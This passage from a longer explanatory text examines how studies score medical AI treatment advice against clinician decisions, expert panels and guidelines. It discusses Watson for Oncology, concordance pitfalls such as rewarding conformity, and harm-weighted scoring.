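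No calculation can recover lesions that none of the tests detected, so some patients need a better test. Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend scanning a subsample with CBCT and correcting for the teeth left unscanned, which costs far less than scanning everyone. They advise against requiring CBCT in every study, because that would limit testing of these systems to places that have the scanners. A team without a scanner can still publish its result as agreement with expert readers, as long as it doesn't call the figure sensitivity to the disease.

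## Why many treatment decisions have no single correct answer

No test can settle which of two good drugs a doctor should have given, whereas a cone-beam CT scan can help settle whether a tooth is diseased. A patient's acceptable set is all the treatment plans that competent clinicians could defend for that patient. A study that scores an AI against only one of these plans (the reference prescription) will count some good recommendations as errors.

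### What the acceptable set can look like

Some treatment decisions do have only one right answer. The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so a woman who becomes pregnant while taking it must stop. An AI that recommends continuing is wrong, even if the doctor on duty made the same mistake.

Acceptable doses usually form a range. For adults with healthy kidneys, a common dose of the antibiotic vancomycin is 15 to 20 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 1,200 to 1,600 mg for someone who weighs 80 kg. If the doctor ordered 1,250 mg and the AI recommends 1,500 mg, both are within the range. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* (Tini, Novi and colleagues, 2025) allowed for such differences in comparing radiotherapy plans for brain tumours. The researchers accepted the AI's dose if it was reasonably close to the expert's, and 81.8%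 of 44 doses met that test.

Other patients have several distinct options. Many people with hepatitis C can take either of two drug combinations, sofosbuvir–velpatasvir or glecaprevir–pibrentasvir. There is no intermediate treatment between the two, so researchers cannot give a recommendation partial credit for being close to the reference treatment. The options can also be different kinds of treatment. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test for software that grades medical reasoning, gives the example of early-stage cancer for which guidelines support either surgery or precisely targeted radiotherapy.

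The right option can also depend on what the patient values. For many men with early prostate cancer, surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring lead to similar survival over 15 years. Surgery more often causes urinary leakage, radiotherapy more often causes bowel trouble, and monitoring means living with an untreated cancer. Two men with identical medical records can rightly choose different treatments, and an AI that reads only those records cannot tell which treatment each man would prefer.

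A single prescription can combine all of these. In the antibiotic example, a severe allergy may rule out penicillin but leave several other drugs, each with a range of doses, and the patient may prefer tablets at home to a drip in hospital. The researchers therefore need to decide separately how to score each part.

### Why records rarely separate disagreement from error

Clinicians can disagree without anyone being wrong. The evidence may be thin, as it is for rare tumours that few trials have studied. Patients want different things. Hospitals also differ in their equipment, staff and drug supplies, so a sensible plan in one city may be impossible in another. Even for a common emergency like sepsis, experienced doctors vary in how much fluid they give. An error, such as overlooking an allergy or misplacing a decimal point, is different because no competent clinician who knew the facts would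 defend it.

A drug chart usually doesn't show whether a doctor had a good reason for an unusual prescription. Suppose a doctor gave levofloxacin where most colleagues would have given ceftriaxone. The pharmacy might have run out of ceftriaxone, the patient might have described a bad reaction to a similar drug, or the doctor might not have known that local bacteria had become resistant to levofloxacin. The chart records the drug and the dose, but seldom the options the doctor considered and rejected.

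Free-text notes are of limited help in judging whether a treatment choice was good. Doctors may explain a choice they know is unusual, but they have no reason to write about a mistake they haven't noticed. The patient's outcome isn't a reliable guide either, because patients often recover after a poor choice and sometimes die after a good one.

### What exact matching rewards

If a patient has three equally good treatment plans, and two clinicians who never make mistakes each pick one at random, the second has a one in three chance of picking the same plan as the first. A study that treated one clinician as the reference would report that the other was wrong in two cases out of three.

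In practice, training and habit make some plans more popular than others. If 60% of clinicians choose plan A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, the chance that two of them agree is the sum of the squared shares:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

The table shows how five imaginary AIs would score if a study compared them with the choices of such clinicians.

| What the AI recommends | Exact matches | Acceptable plans |
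|---|---|---|
| Always plan A | 60% | 100% |
| A, B and C as often as clinicians do | 46% | 100% |
| Always plan B | 30% | 100% |
| Always plan C | 10% | 100% |
| Plan A for 90% of patients, a dangerous plan for 10% | 54% | 90% |

Exact matching rewards conformity, so the AI that always names the most common plan scores highest, although its advice is no better than that of the three below it. The last AI endangers one patient in ten, yet it still scores higher than a flawless clinician, who would match a colleague only 46% of the time.

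Most clinicians may choose plan A because it works better, in which case an AI deserves credit for naming it. But they may also choose it because it is cheap or familiar. If plan C were a new drug with fewer side effects that few doctors had started to use, an AI that always recommended it would score 10%.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, does not solve this problem. In the example, the clinicians agree as often as chance predicts, so their kappa is zero, the same as for people who know nothing about medicine and guess in the same proportions. Real clinicians adapt their choices to each patient, which raises kappa, but any arbitrary part of their choice still lowers it.

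### Nine specialists and twenty invented patients

Neuroendocrine tumours are rare cancers of hormone-producing cells, and specialists often disagree about how to treat them. In *ARTEMIS*, Lamberti, Panzuto and colleagues (2026) asked nine Italian specialists to choose a drug treatment for each of 20 virtual patients, most of whom had cancer that had spread. The reference for each patient was the treatment that the largest number of specialists chose, even if that was fewer than five of the nine. On average, individual specialists matched this reference 63.8% of the time.

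Among only 20 patients, the baseline GPT model matched the reference treatment for 12 (60.0%), and two adapted versions with access to guidelines and 200 past team decisions each matched it for 14 (70.0%). The team had decided beforehand how far an AI could fall below the specialists and still count as "non-inferior". Allowing for chance, the adapted versions met a margin of ten percentage points but not one of five, and the baseline model met neither.

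The specialists whose votes set the reference scored only about 64% against it, so the baseline model's score of 60% doesn't necessarily mean that it was wrong for 40% of the patients. Its closeness to the specialists' score also doesn't show that it was almost as good as a specialist, because an AI that always named the most common answer would have scored 100%. The past decisions may have helped the adapted versions to guess what specialists usually choose, which would raise their scores whether or not it made their advice better.

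The human figure of 63.8% is also uncertain. According to a note in the paper, the comparison left out each specialist's own vote, but the methods section describes a comparison with the whole panel's answer. If the methods section is correct, the figure would be too high, because each specialist helped set the answer they were compared with.

Lamberti and colleagues say that such figures measure "concordance rather than correctness" and regard the specialists' differences as legitimate. Their data offer some support, because the specialists agreed less on patients they reported being less sure about and on faster-growing tumours, as one would expect if hard cases had more acceptable treatments. But people also make more mistakes on hard cases. The researchers did not ask the specialists whether they would accept each other's choices, so the study cannot show how many of the minority answers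 were errors.

### One model, three references

Tini and colleagues asked a simpler question, whether a patient with a brain tumour should have radiotherapy. They followed 101 patients whose cases came before a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists from several fields agree on treatment. The team gave ChatGPT, running the now outdated GPT-4, a short summary of each case and compared its answers with the board's decisions, with those of an independent radiotherapy specialist who read the same summaries and, for the 61 simplest cases only, with European guidelines.

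| Reference | Agreement with ChatGPT | Main kind of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour board | 76% | ChatGPT recommended radiotherapy and the board did not (18 of 24) |
| Independent specialist | 79% | ChatGPT recommended radiotherapy and the specialist did not |
| Guidelines, simplest cases | 76.7% | ChatGPT omitted radiotherapy that the guidelines recommended (14 of 14) |

Changing the reference treatment barely changed the model's overall score, but the model recommended treatment for too many patients compared with the board and too few compared with the guidelines.

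The difference in patients doesn't seem to explain this. The paper's counts imply that about 16 of the 24 mismatches with the board were also among the simplest cases, and that in about 11 of those ChatGPT recommended radiotherapy and the board did not. Of the 60 simple cases the figures appear to cover, the guidelines recommended radiotherapy in 52, ChatGPT in 38 and the board in about 32, so ChatGPT would seem to undertreat if judged against the guidelines and to overtreat if judged against the board.

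Tini and colleagues think the board departed from the guidelines to suit individual patients. That is plausible, since the board knew more about the patients than the summaries contained. But agreement figures cannot prove it, because some of the departures could have been mistakes.

The specialist agreed with the board on 90% of patients. This is a fairer target for ChatGPT than 100%, because the specialist had the same limited information. It also suggests that the short summaries explain only part of ChatGPT's shortfall. (The paper reports a kappa of 0.61 between ChatGPT and the board, but a yes-or-no decision with these mismatches allows at most about 0.53, so the percentages are probably more reliable.)

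Exact matching also gives every mismatch the same weight. ChatGPT advised against radiotherapy for a patient with a newly removed glioblastoma, a fast-growing brain cancer, although guidelines clearly recommend it and leaving it out could shorten the patient's life. It also recommended radiotherapy for a frail 80-year-old with a meningioma, a usually slow-growing tumour, which doctors had found by chance and the board preferred to monitor. The first mismatch is much more likely to be a serious error.

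### Partial credit and credit for any acceptable plan

One apparent solution is to give partial credit for less popular answers. Medical schools do this in script concordance tests, which describe an uncertain case, add a new fact, and ask how that fact affects the argument for a diagnosis or treatment. *Script Concordance Test in Pharmacology* explains that several answers may be acceptable and each earns credit according to how many experts chose it. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* applies the method to LLMs with 750 questions.

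In the usual version, the most common answer earns full credit and the others earn partial credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If the experts split 60/30/10, plan A earns 1, plan B earns 0.5 and plan C earns about 0.17. These are the exact-matching scores of 60%, 30% and 10% divided by 0.6, so this method rewards conformity as strongly as exact matching does. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* found that test-takers can also inflate their scores by choosing the neutral answer to every question.

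Scoring against a set of acceptable treatment plans gives equal credit for each plan in the set. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) does this by classifying equivalent first-line treatments as acceptable variation. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) scores separately whether the AI recommended the reference action and whether the patient would have received adequate care, including through a well-established alternative.

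Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, wrote 25 imaginary hepatitis C cases and had four liver specialists vote on which drug combinations suited each patient. The specialists accepted an average of about two combinations per patient. They accepted sofosbuvir–velpatasvir for 23 patients, glecaprevir–pibrentasvir for 18, and two other combinations for seven and three patients respectively.

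GPT-4 Turbo received credit only if it named every acceptable combination and no others. Its median score over ten runs was 24%. When software gave it the ten most relevant passages from the European guideline, the score rose to 76%.

The paper's abstract also defines a more lenient score, which requires at least one correct combination and no errors, but the results section doesn't report it separately. The table applies both rules and exact matching to a patient who could take either of the main combinations and whose doctor chose glecaprevir–pibrentasvir.

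| AI's answer | Identical to the doctor's choice | At least one acceptable, no errors | All acceptable, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glecaprevir–pibrentasvir | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sofosbuvir–velpatasvir | No | Yes | No |
| Both | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both, plus an unsuitable drug | No | No | No |
| Only an unsuitable drug | No | No | No |

The strict rule rewards completeness, so it suits an AI that shows doctors several options, but it gives no credit to one that names a single excellent treatment. The lenient rule is better for an AI that writes one prescription, though it also rewards a safe default. A program that recommended sofosbuvir–velpatasvir to all patients, regardless of their records, would pass in 23 of the 25 cases (92%). The researchers would notice the problem only if they checked the two remaining patients separately.

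*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) proposes AI systems that recommend a set of valuable treatments, with more options when the evidence is less certain, because forcing a single choice can mislead. A study of such a system has to penalise it for including unsuitable treatments as well as for omitting suitable ones. Otherwise, the system could get a perfect score by listing every available treatment.

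### Extra recommendations

Many treatment plans contain several actions, and an AI may add some that the reference plan lacks. Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, tested this with six breast cancer cases that a hospital team in Hull had discussed again for a recording. Two AIs, MedGemma and ChatGPT-5.2, proposed treatment plans using British guidelines. Each AI received two prompts, one asking directly for a plan and the other asking it to set out the team's reasoning first. Experts then checked whether each proposed action was in the team's plan. If it was not, they judged whether the treatment was real or invented, and whether it could still be appropriate for the patient.

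The last column of the table below combines the reported figures to estimate the share of all proposed actions that were either in the team's plan or appropriate.

| AI and prompt | In the team's plan | Extra | Extras judged appropriate | In the plan or appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, direct | 27% | 73% | 78% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, direct | 29% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| MedGemma, reasoning first | 44% | 56% | 53% | 74% |
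| ChatGPT-5.2, reasoning first | 42% | 58% | 47% | 69% |

MedGemma with the direct prompt ranks last if only the team's own actions count, but first if appropriate extra actions count too. Some of these extra actions may have been steps the team took for granted and didn't say aloud. Invented treatments made up at most 12% of the proposed actions, and neither AI invented any with the direct prompt.

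These figures are rough. They come from only six cases, and the paper's supplement defines the share of appropriate extras differently from the main text, in a way that is hard to reconcile with the results. The experts also judged the extras after reading them, and were asked only whether an action "could" be appropriate, which is an easy test to meet. An AI can therefore score better by adding harmless suggestions that few doctors would object to. The rule also gives every action equal weight, even though omitting chemotherapy and omitting a biopsy can have very different consequences. Dhiman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

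The same team also had the AIs answer "yes", "no" or "not enough information" for each of 66 listed actions. When the team counted "not enough information" as "no", MedGemma found 32% of the recommended actions and ChatGPT found 14%. When the team counted it as "yes", MedGemma found 83% and ChatGPT found 91%. Researchers should therefore decide before the test how to score an AI that declines to answer.

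### Penalties by harm

Some studies avoid a reference plan and ask experts to rate the AI's output. *Comparative performance of four large language models in generating evidence-based exercise prescriptions* (Feng and Wang, 2026) did this for exercise programmes, where nearly every element is a range. Three specialists rated six parts of each programme, including frequency, intensity and progression, from 0 to 10. The best of the four LLMs averaged 50.2 points out of 60. But a total score can hide a dangerous part. A programme would score 50 if it earned zero for intensity because it could provoke a heart attack, and full marks for everything else.

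In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) deal with the lack of a single correct answer by weighting errors by their likely harm. They adapted 100 cases from written questions that general doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9, where 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm and 1 means that taking it could. Reasonable doctors might or might not take actions rated 4 to 6, and an AI loses no marks for harm either way. The doctors could also link equivalent options, such as two suitable antibiotics, to show that a patient needed only one.

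Across 20 LLMs and four specialised medical tools, following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which cannot be found by checking only whether the AI's suggestions were acceptable.

Long, explicit plans score better under this rule. Wu and colleagues say that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the AI had only implied it, and that many omissions concerned patient advice and follow-up visits. The harm is also an expert prediction, since no patient followed the advice.

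The doctors' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions fell within a three-point band 95.5% of the time, compared with 63.8% agreement in the neuroendocrine study. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts small differences as agreement and excludes equivocal actions. Still, it makes sense that clinicians would agree more often on whether a plan is acceptable than on which plan is best.

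The main drawback is the amount of work. Three ratings for each of 4,249 actions come to 12,747 ratings for only 100 cases. At that rate, the hospital in the antibiotic example would need more than 127,000 ratings for its 1,000 patients. It would be less work to show the two specialists only the AI's plan and the doctor's plan for each patient, without saying which is which, and ask whether each is acceptable and how much harm it could do. They should rate the plans even when the AI and the doctor agree, because rechecking only disagreements introduces bias.

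## Using the treating clinician's decision as the reference

The hospital's researchers could score their antibiotic AI most easily by dropping the panel and comparing each recommendation with what the doctor prescribed. This kind of reference is very common. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of software that recommends cancer treatment. In every study, the reference was a decision by clinicians, usually made at the team meeting or by the doctors who treated the patient.

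The argument for this reference has three premises:

- The clinician knew the patient and may have noticed things that nobody wrote down.
- The decision was real, so it had to be feasible in that hospital, and someone was responsible for the result.
- The hospital recorded a decision for everyone it treated, so researchers don't lose patients who lack a test result.

All three are largely true, but they don't show that an AI that agrees with the clinician is good. That would also require the clinician's decision to have been right and the other choices to have been worse.

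### What the clinician knew

A mismatch between the AI's recommendation and the clinician's decision is harder to interpret the more the clinician knew that isn't in the file. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a blog post by one of the company's doctors, describes a patient who wanted the best treatment that would not cause nausea or hair loss, because her daughter was getting married the following month. If her file lists only the drugs she received, an AI that recommends the most effective regimen will be marked wrong, although both its choice and the clinician's were sensible.

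Wu, Aseem and colleagues report that cancer teams that departed from the advice of guideline-based software gave reasons such as the patient's age, another illness or a place in a clinical trial. *Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy*, a Chinese study, also mentions patients' preferences and social support.

A hospital could reasonably count such mismatches against the AI, since an AI that works only from files will give the same unsuitable advice in live care. But the score doesn't show whether the AI lacked information or used it badly, and these problems need different solutions.

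### Mistakes, habits and unequal care

Real decisions can be wrong. Some doctors in the Bucharest study, for example, prescribed inactive antibiotics. Doctors also tend to prescribe what they learned to prescribe in training. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) showed breast cancer cases to three specialists in New Jersey and compared their choices with those of Watson for Oncology, an AI that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital. One of the three had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering five years earlier. She chose Watson's preferred treatment in 84% of her cases, compared with 75% for her colleagues. The difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with agreement with Watson depending partly on where a doctor has worked.

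Clinicians may also treat similar patients differently for nonmedical reasons. A reference based on past treatment can carry over this inequality, as happened with the cost labels that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. Patients' finances can also affect treatment. McNamara and colleagues cite Chinese research in which economic constraints were the main reason for disagreement with Watson. If a patient received a cheaper drug because she couldn't afford a better one, the cheaper drug becomes the study's correct answer.

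Unequal care in the reference can make a fair AI look biased. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 patients with broken bones, all of whom need a strong painkiller. Doctors gave it to 80 patients in the first group and 60 in the second. An AI that recommends the painkiller to everyone has a concordance of 80% in the first group and 60% in the second, so it seems to work worse for the group that doctors undertreated more. An AI that copies the doctors has a concordance of 100% in both. With this reference, the AI that repeats the inequality would look fairer in the fairness analysis that STARD-AI requires.

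### Whether the decision was independent of the AI

Researchers can find a recorded decision for almost every treated patient, but they must keep it out of the files that the AI reads and make sure that the AI didn't influence it. The AI can't have influenced decisions made before the hospital had it. In a service that already uses the AI, clinicians may have read its advice before deciding. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list, the review treats this figure as concordance and not as an unbiased measure of accuracy.

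Seeing an AI system's advice can have a large effect on a clinician's decision. In McNamara and colleagues' study, cancer doctors who did not specialise in breast cancer chose a treatment that Watson classed as acceptable in 75.5% of cases before they saw its options and in 95.3% afterwards. Concordance rose by about 20 percentage points although Watson's advice had not changed.

A doctor and an AI can make the same mistake even when neither influences the other. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), the AI's diagnosis was wrong in 47 consultations where the physician could not see it, and the physician gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of them (40.4%). When physicians could see the AI's wrong diagnosis, they repeated it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), though the difference could be due to chance. A concordance study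 would count all of these shared errors as successes.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology is the best-known system whose makers promoted it with concordance figures. IBM released it in 2015, and hospitals in many countries adopted it. It sorted each patient's treatment options into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

In December 2016, S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, presented a comparison of Watson with the hospital's tumour board on 638 cases of breast cancer. Healio's *IBM Watson for Oncology platform highly concordant with physician recommendations* (2016) reported that the two agreed in 90% of cases. "The scope was not to determine who was more right or less right," Somashekhar told a press conference.

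The published version, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), gave the figure as 93%. It also concluded that Watson might help with treatment decisions, especially at centres with few breast cancer experts. That conclusion needs evidence that Watson's advice is good, which the study was not designed to provide.

The 93% figure also depends on a generous definition of agreement. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, examined the paper's results and found much lower figures for the first comparison.

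| What counted as agreement | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The board's original choice was Watson's "recommended" treatment | 46% |
| The board's original choice was "recommended" or "for consideration" | 73% |
| The same, after the board reconsidered the disagreements | 93% |

Coiera points out that the paper doesn't report how many treatments Watson listed "for consideration". A longer list is more likely to include the board's choice. Two doctors also read each case and entered the details by hand, so Watson did not have to extract the important facts from the records.

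The rise from 73% to 93% came from a second review in 2016, in which the board reconsidered the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, without seeing Watson's advice. In about three quarters of these cases, the board changed its decision to one concordant with Watson's advice. IBM took this as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science. That may be partly true, because some treatments and guidelines were newer than the original decisions. But concordance could only rise, because the board rechecked only the disagreements. The original decisions were also a poor reference if the board no longer stood by so many of them within about two years.

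IBM also interpreted agreement and disagreement differently. Concordance was only 45% for breast cancer that had spread. "Watson wasn't wrong," the company's doctor wrote, explaining that the care team had often overridden good advice because of a patient's circumstances. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning, a match doesn't show that Watson was right. Someone would have to examine the cases to find out.

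### Whose decisions Watson matched

According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Watson's recommendations came entirely from human trainers, who taught it how to treat patients with particular characteristics. Comparing Watson with a tumour board in India therefore largely meant comparing one group of doctors with another. Agreement is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what the software adds.

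This choice of reference also helps to explain why concordance varied so much between hospitals. It ranged from 23.2% to 95.8% across the 26 Watson studies that Wu, Aseem and colleagues reviewed. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* reports concordance of 96% for lung cancer in Bengaluru and 49% for certain stomach cancers at a hospital in South Korea, and attributes the low figure to local guidelines and the availability of drugs. The cancer doctor who wrote the post also describes asking colleagues about a patient and getting several different but reasonable opinions.

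Concordance also varied with whether the reference was a team or a single doctor. *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology* (Draulis, Rhee and colleagues, 2020) combined nine breast cancer studies with 4,427 patients. Watson agreed with tumour boards in 90.7% of cases and with individual clinicians in 59.9%. The review suggests that boards follow evidence and guidelines more closely. But two Indian studies supplied 82% of the patients in the tumour board group, and in one of them the board had reconsidered its disagreements, as described above. A single Chinese study supplied 69% of the patients in the individual clinician group. Differences between countries and methods could therefore explain much of the gap.

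### The Bangkok study

A team at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, working with IBM, asked whether doctors or Watson were right when they disagreed (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*). The patients had breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer, and their doctors had chosen treatments without seeing Watson's advice. The researchers paired each treatment with one that Watson recommended, which gave 313 pairs. The two plans were identical in 166 pairs (53%). For the other 147, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged both plans without knowing which was Watson's.

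| Panel's verdict on the two plans | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable and about equally good | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the clinician's preferred | 14 |
| Only the clinician's acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |
| Total | 147 |

If the clinicians' decisions had been the reference, all 147 mismatches would have counted as Watson's errors. The panel rejected Watson's plan in 75 of them (about half) and the clinician's plan in 47 (almost a third). In one case, the clinician had given a woman with breast cancer a hormone-blocking drug, but the panel thought her large tumour needed chemotherapy, as Watson had recommended.

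The clinicians still did better than Watson overall. When both plans were acceptable but one was better, the panel split almost evenly, preferring Watson's plan 18 times and the clinicians' 14 times. But the panel found Watson's plan unacceptable much more often than the clinicians'. For example, Watson recommended a drug combination for a 75-year-old with lung cancer, and the panel rejected it because the side effects would be too severe at that age.

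The panel's standard probably favoured the clinicians, because "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practice. A plan that was good medicine but unusual in Bangkok could fail. The panel met in 2019 to judge treatments from 2017 and 2018, so some plans may also have failed only because practice had changed.

Nobody reviewed the 166 identical pairs. If all of them were acceptable, 76% of Watson's plans and 85% of the clinicians' plans were acceptable, but Watson and the clinician may have made the same mistake in some of them. The panel rejected both plans in 28 of the pairs it did judge. For one patient with rectal cancer, Watson and the clinician had proposed similar treatments, and the panel considered both out of date.

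### Concordance with homeopaths

Researchers can calculate concordance even when there is no good reason to trust the reference. Homeopathy treats illness with highly diluted substances, and there is no reliable evidence that its remedies work better than a placebo. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the notes of 100 people who had visited a homeopathy teaching clinic with complaints such as coughs and colds. The reference was the first remedy the practitioner recommended, even if the client did not get better or the practitioner later changed the remedy.

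On average, the practitioner's remedy was among a chatbot's suggestions in 36.5% of cases and was its top suggestion in 20.8%. These figures look like those in any other concordance study, and a chatbot trained to imitate homeopaths could presumably reach 90%. It would then be better at predicting what homeopaths recommend, but that would not be evidence that the remedies help patients.

Doherty and colleagues acknowledge that their reference favoured the practitioners, because they did not check how clients responded to the first remedy or whether a chatbot's choice matched a later remedy. They also report a kappa of about 0.5 for first choices, which they interpret as moderate agreement between chatbots and practitioners. Kappa cannot be higher than the raw agreement rate, which was 20.8%, so the figure can't measure that agreement. The paper's counts give a kappa of about 0.5 if each chatbot's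 result is recorded only as a match or a mismatch, so the reported figure seems to measure how often the four chatbots matched or missed the practitioner on the same cases.

Researchers in conventional medicine also sometimes treat agreement as accuracy. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that an AI's recommendations matched physicians' choices in 87.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76, and concludes that this reflects "accurate alignment rather than random agreement". The kappa makes chance an unlikely explanation, but two homeopaths from the same school might also have a high kappa. The evidence that antibiotics work much better than homeopathic remedies comes from trials and laboratory tests, not from doctors' agreement with an AI.

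### The virtual urgent care study

In another study, reviewers judged a sample of the agreements between the AI and the doctors as well as the disagreements, and rated the AI higher. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine*) examined 461 visits to an online clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. The patients were adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. Before each video consultation, an AI made by K Health asked the patient about 25 questions in a chat, read their medical record, and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals.

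The researchers counted a visit as concordant only if the AI and the physician agreed on all of these, including the drug and its dose. Of the 461 visits, 262 (56.8%) were concordant. At least two experienced physicians then rated both plans for all 199 discordant visits and a random sample of 85 concordant ones. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 461 visits.

| Rating | AI | Treating physician |
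|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

If the physician's decision had been the reference, the AI would have been counted as wrong in 43.2% of visits. The reviewers rated the AI's advice inadequate or potentially harmful in 13.9% of visits, compared with 20.7% for the physicians' advice. The reviewers gave both the same rating in 67.9% of visits, rated the AI higher in 20.8% and the physician higher in 11.3%.

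The AI's advantage was largest for urinary symptoms, where reviewers rated it higher in 40.8% of visits and the physician higher in 9.2%. When the AI did better overall, it was often because the physician had omitted a useful test or prescribed without good reason. Physicians were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department and at adapting when patients changed their story during the call.

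Several features of the study give good reason to doubt the size of the AI's lead. The reviewers could tell which plan came from the AI because the formats differed, although they did not know who the patient or physician was. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the reviewing. Care also had to follow guidelines to be rated "optimal", and K Health had built guideline-based rules into the AI. In 114 of the 199 disagreements, the first two reviewers' ratings were so far apart that a third reviewer had to join them, which suggests many of the ratings were matters of judgement.

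The study also left out visits that the AI might have handled badly. The researchers chose types of symptom on which the AI had already been accurate. They also excluded 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which the AI gave no advice because it was uncertain whether the patient needed emergency care. The physicians could have scrolled down to read the AI's suggestions, and nobody knows how often they did. If some of them followed the suggestions, physicians who had not seen them would have agreed with the AI less often. Zeltzer and colleagues also had no data on what happened to the patients afterwards.

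Despite these weaknesses, the study is worth comparing with the one in Bangkok. The two AIs had similar concordance with clinicians, 53% in Bangkok and 56.8% in the online clinic, although the studies defined a match differently. Yet reviewers in Bangkok preferred the clinicians' plans overall, while those in the online clinic preferred the AI's. Readers therefore could not have predicted the reviewers' preferences from concordance alone.

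### What concordance can support

Concordance is useful for finding cases that deserve a second look. In Bangkok, a review of the mismatches found 47 treatment plans by the hospital's own doctors that its specialists considered unacceptable. If the researchers in the antibiotic example have little time, they could start with patients for whom several AIs agree with each other but not with the doctor. Doherty and colleagues suggest the same for the ten cases in which all four chatbots chose the same remedy and the practitioner chose another. Estimating error rates would also require a random sample of the agreements, like the one Zeltzer and colleagues used.

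The treating clinician's decision can also serve as an early check of whether an AI's advice is plausible, whether on antibiotics or ventilator settings. Suppose two of the hospital's doctors would choose the same antibiotic for 60% of patients. An AI that matches the treating doctors' prescriptions 55% of the time shows no obvious fault, but one that matches them 5% of the time probably has a basic problem, such as reading weights in the wrong units. Passing this check doesn't establish that a system is safe.

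The clinician's decision is the right reference for describing current practice. If the AI matches the prescribed drug for 60% of the hospital's 1,000 patients, managers can expect doctors to receive different advice for about 400 of every 1,000 patients, and can plan for the time doctors will need to consider it. Comparing concordance between wards could also show where practice varies.

McNamara and colleagues used Watson in a similar way. For each of 88 breast cancer cases, they looked up the most common treatment among similar patients in a database covering 30 American cancer centres. Watson did not recommend that treatment in 17 cases (19.3%). They see this as evidence that doctors need decision support, but it shows only that Watson and common practice differed. Finding out which was better would require another reference.

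## Using guidelines as the reference

A clinical guideline gives researchers a reference that doesn't depend on what one doctor happened to prescribe. It is a set of written recommendations for treating a condition, usually from a professional society or a government health body. The hospital's researchers could score their antibiotic AI against the guideline the hospital's doctors are supposed to follow. But guideline committees write for clinicians, so the researchers would first have to turn the text into a scoring key.

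### From text to scoring key

The researchers first work out which branch of the guideline applies to the patient. They then list the actions it requires and decide how serious each kind of deviation would be. Suppose a patient has moderately severe pneumonia and a severe penicillin allergy, and the guideline calls for levofloxacin, a blood culture before the first dose and a repeat blood test two days later. The table rates some possible answers on a four-point scale from *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a Google study from November 2026.

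| Score | Category | Meaning | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adherent or acceptable | Follows the recommendation or a suitable alternative | Levofloxacin and both tests |
| 3 | Minor deviation | Not ideal, but safe | Levofloxacin and the culture, but no repeat blood test |
| 2 | Moderate deviation | An important omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | Doxycycline tablets, which the guideline reserves for mild pneumonia |
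| 1 | Major deviation | A contraindicated drug, an unsafe dose or a missed emergency | Amoxicillin, despite the allergy |

An error in the first step carries through to the later ones. If the researchers wrongly classify the pneumonia as mild, the answer key will count doxycycline as correct and levofloxacin as incorrect.

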